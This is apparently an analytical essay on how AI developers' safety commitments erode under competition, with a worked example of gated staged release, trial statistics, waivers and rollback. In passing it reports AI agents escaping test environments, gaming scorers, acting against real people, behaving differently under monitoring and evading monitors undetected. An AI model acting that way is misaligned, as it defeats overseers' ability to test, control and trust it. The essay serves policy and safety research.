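Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The reduction also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster, from cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the two amounts are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if this is 1 or more.

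With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. In that case, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Similarly, one of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

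The model is much simpler than the real industry. It has only one race, in which every precaution slows a team down and no law or customer punishes carelessness. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 shows that a company with close competitors can sometimes wait. The result on information concerns the teams' capabilities, so it is not an argument against publishing safeguards or test results.

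The model's advice to reduce enmity and reach agreements is more useful. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases citing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time. According to the institute, the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge, which means they lack a minimum, a gate and a gatekeeper.

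### How published commitments changed

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

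Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to every criterion would score 51%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard for a young industry, so the low scores do not by themselves show that the companies are reckless. The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether the promises are wise or the companies keep them. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still contained the commitment to pause.

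No company scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. As in Block 2004, there is often no numerical safety minimum that could later be relaxed.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted publications |
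| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | AI research substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors | May consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors |

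xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before it published the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This is the clearest example of a developer dropping a threshold that its own model had crossed, though the companies may have had better internal practices than their documents suggest.

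In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, readers could not learn about 64% of the important changes from the developer's own announcement or changelog. This fell to 30% when a vague mention was enough. Under the strict standard, developers left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

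These figures need some caution because a language model did the first round of coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted changes that were partly stronger and partly weaker as weakenings, which raises the 75%. Even so, the smaller study by Stelling and colleagues found change in the same direction. Zhu recommends that developers list every change, because readers cannot tell from a general justification what they have lost.

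### How to tell a correction from erosion

Some minimum requirements should change. The people who write them often know little about the finished product, and a requirement that made sense for an old aircraft or a weaker model may later be pointless. The cases suggest six signs that distinguish a justified correction from a gradual weakening of standards.

| Sign | Suggests a correction | Suggests erosion |
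|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change comes before anyone knows the test result | The change follows a failed or late test |
| Reason | The need has changed, or people understand it better | The product cannot reach the old value in time |
| Test method | A new test brings a recalculated minimum | The old number stays beside an easier test |
| Decision-maker | Someone with no stake in the date | The people responsible for the date |
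| Record | The first value stays visible and waivers expire | A new baseline replaces the old one |
| Direction | Some changes make the minimum stricter | Nearly all changes make it weaker |

No single sign is enough to tell whether a change to a requirement is a correction or erosion. The reason for the F-35B's longer take-off suggests a correction, but the timing suggests erosion. The F-35A's new flight profile was more realistic, but the council kept the old minimum even though the new test was easier. The direction of a single change is weak evidence, and even a long series of weakenings may mean only that the first minimums were too ambitious.

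Anthropic removed its promise to pause far more openly than most of these changes were made, publishing a long explanation and a marked-up copy of the policy. The change was still a weakening rather than a correction, because several of the company's reasons concerned what it could achieve, the people who decided had products to release, and no equally firm commitment replaced the promise.

Timing is probably the easiest sign for outsiders to check, because they can compare the date of a change with the date of a test. Who makes the decision may matter more for preventing erosion. The Columbia board recommended an independent authority over all technical requirements and waivers, and one of its members, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

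### Where the comparison with defence fails

Most defence minimums describe something the buyer wants, such as range or payload. If a fighter can't fly far enough, its pilots will notice and complain. A safety minimum concerns harm that may not occur for years, so a weak safeguard can look as good as a strong one until somebody attacks it. Erosion of a minimum is therefore likely to be harder to notice in AI than it was for the F-35's range.

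The military that buys a weapon suffers much of the harm if it falls short, whereas a dangerous AI model would mostly harm people outside the company that built it. The contrast is only partial, because the Marines who died in V-22 crashes had no say in the aircraft's test plan. Still, defence programmes normally have a separate buyer and contractor, while an AI developer writes the requirement, builds the model, tests it and approves the release.

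Engineers design a weapon to reach a stated performance, but AI developers may not know which safeguards a model needs until they have trained and tested it. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which is a poor method if one accident could be global or irreversible. They also warn that a model might hide its abilities during a test. A helicopter cannot do this. A model may also try to cheat, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company largely to learn how to fool the scorer. Test results at an AI gate may therefore be less trustworthy than those from a flight test, even if the developer runs every test it planned.

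Other differences favour AI. AI tests are quicker to repeat, and a developer that keeps control of the weights can withdraw a model within a day, whereas fully repairing the V-22's gearbox will take until 2034.

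## A staged release of a frontier model, worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and wants to release it in five stages. The developer's own staff would use the model first, followed by vetted security teams, a limited number of paying companies and then the general public. Finally, the developer would publish the weights. The numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic would apply to a real release.

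The example covers one hazard, a user who tries to get serious help with a cyberattack. Each try counts as a hazardous attempt, and the safeguards fail if the user gets help that independent experts would consider useful for the attack. The safety minimum is the highest failure rate the gatekeeper will accept, and the target is a tenth of that rate.

### From an acceptable risk to a failure rate

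Someone first has to decide how many failures are acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a particular harm may become, and use it to help set their capability thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers most often judge whether a risk is acceptable by capability thresholds alone. These capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside factors, such as who might carry out an attack.

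Suppose the gatekeeper will accept a 1.2% chance per year that the model contributes to a cyberattack costing more than $100 million. If one safeguard failure in 1,000 leads to such an attack, the safeguards can fail 12 times a year, or once a month. The same allowance applies at every stage.

The one-in-1,000 figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates for AI are so unreliable. The gatekeeper can largely follow this advice by using the estimate to help set the failure rate and then comparing test results with that rate at each gate.

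Many industries use two risk thresholds, much like a minimum and a target. UK nuclear regulators treat the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to an individual member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A weapons programme can freely trade away performance above the minimum, but this rule would require an AI developer to keep improving its safeguards until it reached the target or could show that the next improvement was not worth the cost.

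The allowance covers only one hazard and one company. A developer that also has to control biological risks and sabotage should divide its total allowance among all these hazards. If five companies each used the full 1.2%, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be almost 6%.

### Why the minimum must tighten as access widens

The expected number of failures is the number of hazardous attempts multiplied by the failure rate. If the safeguards fail in 0.1% of attempts, 1,000 attempts a month lead to about one failure, and 100,000 lead to about 100. To keep failures level when attempts grow a hundredfold, the developer must make the failure rate a hundred times lower.

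| Stage | Hazardous attempts per month | Minimum (highest failure rate) | Target | Trials without a failure needed to show the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 10 | 10% | 1% | 30 |
| Vetted users | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 300 |
| Limited commercial access | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| General access | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 300,000 |
| Open weights | Unknown | No workable rate | No workable rate | Needs a different test |

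A developer that kept its published minimum at 0.1% at every stage would therefore allow a hundred times more failures at general access. For the same reason, the safeguards in the earlier example, which block 95% of attempts, would be inadequate for a popular product. At 100,000 attempts a month, they would fail 5,000 times.

### How many trials the gatekeeper needs

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials without a failure to make that chance 5% or less. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* trials. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

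Safeguards that only just met the minimum, with a true failure rate of exactly 0.001%, would almost certainly fail this test, because they would get through 300,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. Safeguards that met the target would pass 74% of the time. The gatekeeper could make the test fairer by allowing one failure in about 474,000 trials, which gives the same confidence and lets safeguards at the target pass 92% of the time. But it has to choose this rule before the trials begin.

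Experience from an earlier stage can't replace these trials. Limited commercial access brings only 1,000 hazardous attempts a month, so it would take 25 years to observe 300,000 of them, even if the developer noticed every failure.

For hazards that could kill many people, trials alone cannot provide enough evidence. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest of these limits is 12,000 times stricter than 1.2%, so with the other assumptions unchanged, the gate for general access would require 3.6 billion trials without a failure. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

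### Attackers who learn from one another

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that every trial has the same chance of failure. Real attackers break both assumptions because they rephrase requests that fail and can reuse and share any technique that works.

Suppose testers reach 300,000 trials by combining 30 jailbreak techniques with 10,000 harmful requests. If success depends mainly on the technique, they have run only about 30 independent trials. The 95% upper limit on the chance that the next technique works is then about 10%, far above 0.001%. This limit also assumes that the 30 techniques resemble those that attackers will invent later, which is doubtful if the testers took them from public lists.

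*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to measure protection against persistent attackers. It describes a hypothetical developer that pays skilled testers to defeat its safeguards and records how long they take to obtain each harmful answer. The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the model. If a model would save an amateur 100 hours of work but getting past its safeguards takes 150 hours, the amateur gains nothing from using it.

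Clymer and colleagues also assume that each misuse attempt is independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They warn that safeguards may weaken after release because many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them, so they want testing to continue for as long as the model is available.

According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but they could still bypass every system they tested. The gate for general access should therefore have a second requirement, for example that 20 skilled testers find no universal jailbreak in 100 hours each. Passing this test would not prove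 that no universal jailbreak exists, but it would give the developer a measure of the effort needed to find one.

### Testing time and the pace of new models

Automated trials are much faster than trials by human experts. If each automated trial takes a minute and the developer runs 1,000 at once, 300,000 trials take five hours. A team of 100 experts who each make five serious attempts a day would need 600 days, even if they worked weekends.

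By then the model would be obsolete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, the newest models' time horizons would be about 45 times longer after 600 days. ErnestScribbler separately reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, although the individual horizons were much less certain. Time horizons don't measure hacking ability, but they give a reasonable idea of how quickly evidence goes out of date.

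A month is a more realistic period for a gate. The 100 experts could make 15,000 attempts in that time. If none succeeded, and the attempts were independent, testers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.02%, low enough to allow 5,000 hazardous attempts a month. Expert testing alone could therefore support five times the exposure of limited commercial access, but only a twentieth of the exposure at general access. The developer has to rely on automated attacks for the rest, and these raise the problem of independence.

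Even a month is a long time when developers release models quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated the newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Better capability tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that measuring the difficulty of 50 new 32-hour tasks, by having two people complete each one, would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The cost matters for the gate because the developer must know how capable a model is to tell which safety minimum applies.

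### When testers miss failures

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice half, 300,000 trials without a recorded failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.002%, and the developer needs 600,000 trials to show that it is below 0.001%. If they notice 10%, the developer needs three million.

A harmful action is difficult to detect when a model works as an agent, because it may be one of hundreds of steps. Developers typically use another AI model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. Before several models were released, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well such monitoring works. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report behind that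 post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor that reads that reasoning to go on. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested managed only six-minute problems.

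凤凰网科技 also reports that models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. This is a more serious problem than missed failures, because extra trials do not help if a model behaves better in tests than in use. Clymer and colleagues assumed that test behaviour would be representative, partly because models then did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That reason looks weaker now, but their other reason, that a model with harmful goals of its own would be unlikely to aim to help amateur attackers, still seems sound. The evidence on misuse by outsiders is therefore probably more trustworthy than the evidence on how a model behaves when its developer uses it as an agent.

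### A separate gate for internal use

It would be a mistake for the developer to begin internal use after just 30 trials, with safeguards that fail up to 10% of the time, even though the formula allows it. Staff will rarely ask for help with a crime, so the main dangers at this stage are that the model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or that someone steals its weights. Theft would take the model from the first stage to something like the last, skipping the gates between them.

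AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI had experienced this in one of its own cybersecurity tests, when AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. It made the changes and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. These conditions were specific enough to serve as a gate, although AISI both set them and judged whether it had met them.

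The internal gate in this example has four conditions:

- A separate security team tries to get out of the test environment and fails.
- The monitoring system detects all of 300 staged escape attempts, which gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar ones.
- A person on duty can stop every run without asking for approval.
- No employee can copy the weights alone.

The monitoring condition is hard to meet. In the weakest of AISI's simulated environments, according to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor saw only the model's actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most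 complex actions, which suggests that stronger isolation would also make monitoring more effective. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that how well many monitoring techniques work, and where they fail, is poorly understood, so the developer should not count on monitoring to make up for weak isolation.

### Four failures and ten days to launch

Suppose the model has passed the gates for the first three stages. The developer has announced general access for 1 March, and a competitor plans to launch the same week. On 19 February, the 300,000 automated trials finish with four failures.

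The measured rate is 0.0013%, but four failures could also come from somewhat worse safeguards. The 95% upper limit is about 0.003%, which would mean three failures a month instead of one. The model has missed its minimum. Staff who want to launch on time could still make the result look like a pass:

- They could report the measured rate, which rounds to 0.001%, and leave out the upper limit.
- They could dismiss the four attacks as unrealistic, which leaves no failures.
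- They could fix the four weaknesses and run the same attacks again, although this would test only whether the model resists attacks its developers have already seen.
- They could repeat the test with new attacks until it produced no failures. Safeguards that fail at exactly the maximum rate have a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. At five hours a run, there is plenty of time for ten.

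The developer can rule out all of these by completing a written test plan before the trials begin. The plan should specify the attacks, the number of trials, the failures allowed and how the upper limit will be used. It should also limit repeat runs and set a stricter standard for every run if it allows more than one. With two runs, each needs about 369,000 trials without a failure to keep the combined chance of wrongly passing at or below 5%. If staff dispute a failure, experts who do not know how the test is going should decide whether it counts.

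Koessler and colleagues give the general argument for fixing limits in advance, which is that companies have strong incentives to claim afterwards that a risk is acceptable. But they also note that a fixed limit increases the incentive to produce a low estimate of the risk. Fixing the minimum without fixing the test would therefore only shift the pressure from the minimum to the test.

The developer could also honestly keep the 1 March launch date by opening the model to 30% of the public then and to everyone once it passed a new test. At an upper limit of 0.003%, the safeguards are good enough for about 33,000 hazardous attempts a month. This plan works only if hazardous attempts grow in proportion to the number of users. Attackers may be among the first to sign up, so the developer should choose the 30% at random from existing customers rather than by order of application.

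### Who decides on 1 March

If the developer's chief executive decides whether the model passes the gate, the decision will be quick and well informed. But the chief executive also announced the date, and people outside the company may never learn about the four failures. The written plan still helps because staff can point to it, but the chief executive can overrule them.

A board is further from the launch and can delay it. But it relies on managers for information and has a duty to the company, so it may accept a confident explanation of why the four failures do not matter. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could trigger a duty to notify the board or a regulator, which could then veto the decision or have to approve it. A board would be more useful in this role if the testers reported to it directly. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer pay testers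 well for defeating the safeguards and give them no shares in the company, so that they have no reason to want the model to pass.

An outside body has no product to launch, and is the most likely of the three to refuse full access or insist on the 30%. It would need the test plan in January and access to the results as they came in, or it would hardly have time to reach a decision. It would also need the right to explain its decision publicly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Even researchers at the two organisations, who could see that evidence, were very uncertain how to interpret it. An outside gatekeeper could therefore make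 a better decision than the developer and still be unable to show the public why.

The outside body should probably decide whether to allow general access, because failures at that stage would mostly harm people with no connection to the company. It could leave smaller decisions, such as adding a few vetted users, to the board, as long as total hazardous attempts stayed within the limit for that stage.

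### Waivers that expire

The gatekeeper might decide that a full launch is worth the extra risk, perhaps because the model also helps defenders. It could then grant a waiver that allows a failure rate of 0.003%. A 60-day waiver would add about four expected failures. If the waiver had no end date, it would add 24 a year, and the developer of the next model could present 0.003% as normal.

With a 60-day waiver, the developer must pass a new test or access falls back to 30% on the last day. A permanent waiver would stay in force until someone found the time and evidence to withdraw it. Sixty days is also shorter than the two and a half months between the two Opus models, so the waiver would probably end before a successor could inherit it. The gatekeeper should publish each waiver and allow no more than one renewal, because repeated renewals would make it effectively permanent.

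### Rules for changing the minimum

The minimum depends on estimates of the acceptable risk, the share of failures that lead to serious attacks, and the number of hazardous attempts, any of which may be wrong. If the developer finds that general access brings 300,000 hazardous attempts a month instead of 100,000, the highest acceptable failure rate must fall to about 0.0003%. If evidence shows that only one failure in 2,000 leads to a serious attack, the acceptable rate can double.

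The developer should have to say which estimate it wants to change and provide evidence for the new value. A looser minimum should apply only to models the developer has not yet tested, so that it cannot loosen the minimum to pass a model that has just failed. A stricter minimum should apply at once, because users already face the risk. The document should keep the original values and show the total change since the first version.

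The gatekeeper also needs a rule for competitors' models. Developers increasingly measure the risk a model adds to some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they use different and inconsistent baselines. Koessler and colleagues warned that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The gatekeeper could avoid this by counting only models already available and updating the baseline on fixed dates.

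### Rollback

If the failure rate rises after release, the developer should use the table of stages to find the widest stage whose minimum the safeguards still meet, and return to it. Suppose new attacks raise the rate to 0.05%. That would mean 50 failures a month at general access but only one every two months at limited commercial access, so going back one stage would be enough.

A universal jailbreak could require the developer to restrict access much further. If it raised the failure rate to 10%, general access would lead to 10,000 failures a month, and only internal use would be within the allowance. The developer might avoid withdrawing the whole model by sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker one, as Anthropic does with requests its filters flag.

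The response also has to be quick. Clymer and colleagues gave their hypothetical developer a month to respond. In their simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because amateurs needed a long time to complete an attack. They acknowledged that a month would be too slow if users could cause large-scale harm within days, a realistic concern with cyberattacks. In this example, a month's delay would lead to about 10,000 failures and a day's delay to about 330. Staff should therefore be allowed to roll the model back before they finish investigating, and should rehearse the rollback before launch.

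### Publishing the weights

As with GPT-2, the developer cannot roll back the release once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the failure rate against a determined attacker is close to 100%. The number of attempts is unknown because the developer can no longer see them. Attackers may also find ways to make the model more capable than it was during testing.

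The last gate therefore has to depend on what the model can do without any safeguards. Some developers might argue that open models help society defend itself, for example by finding flaws that defenders can fix. Clymer and colleagues left this argument out of their safety case, though they thought their risk model could include the effect if someone estimated its size. The estimate would have to account for how quickly defenders install fixes, and the backlog in open-source software after Project Glasswing is not encouraging.

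A more practical test would compare the unprotected model with the best models that people can already download. Suppose experts complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks with the existing models. To show that the new model does not raise this by more than five percentage points, testers would need about 1,000 attempts with the new model and another 1,000 with the existing ones. If the new model is clearly better, the developer should keep the weights private.

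The developer might not have to wait long before trying again. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But a developer that publishes its weights as soon as others catch up also raises the baseline for the next developer. The gatekeeper should therefore check both how much risk the latest open model adds and how much open models have added in total since the first comparison.
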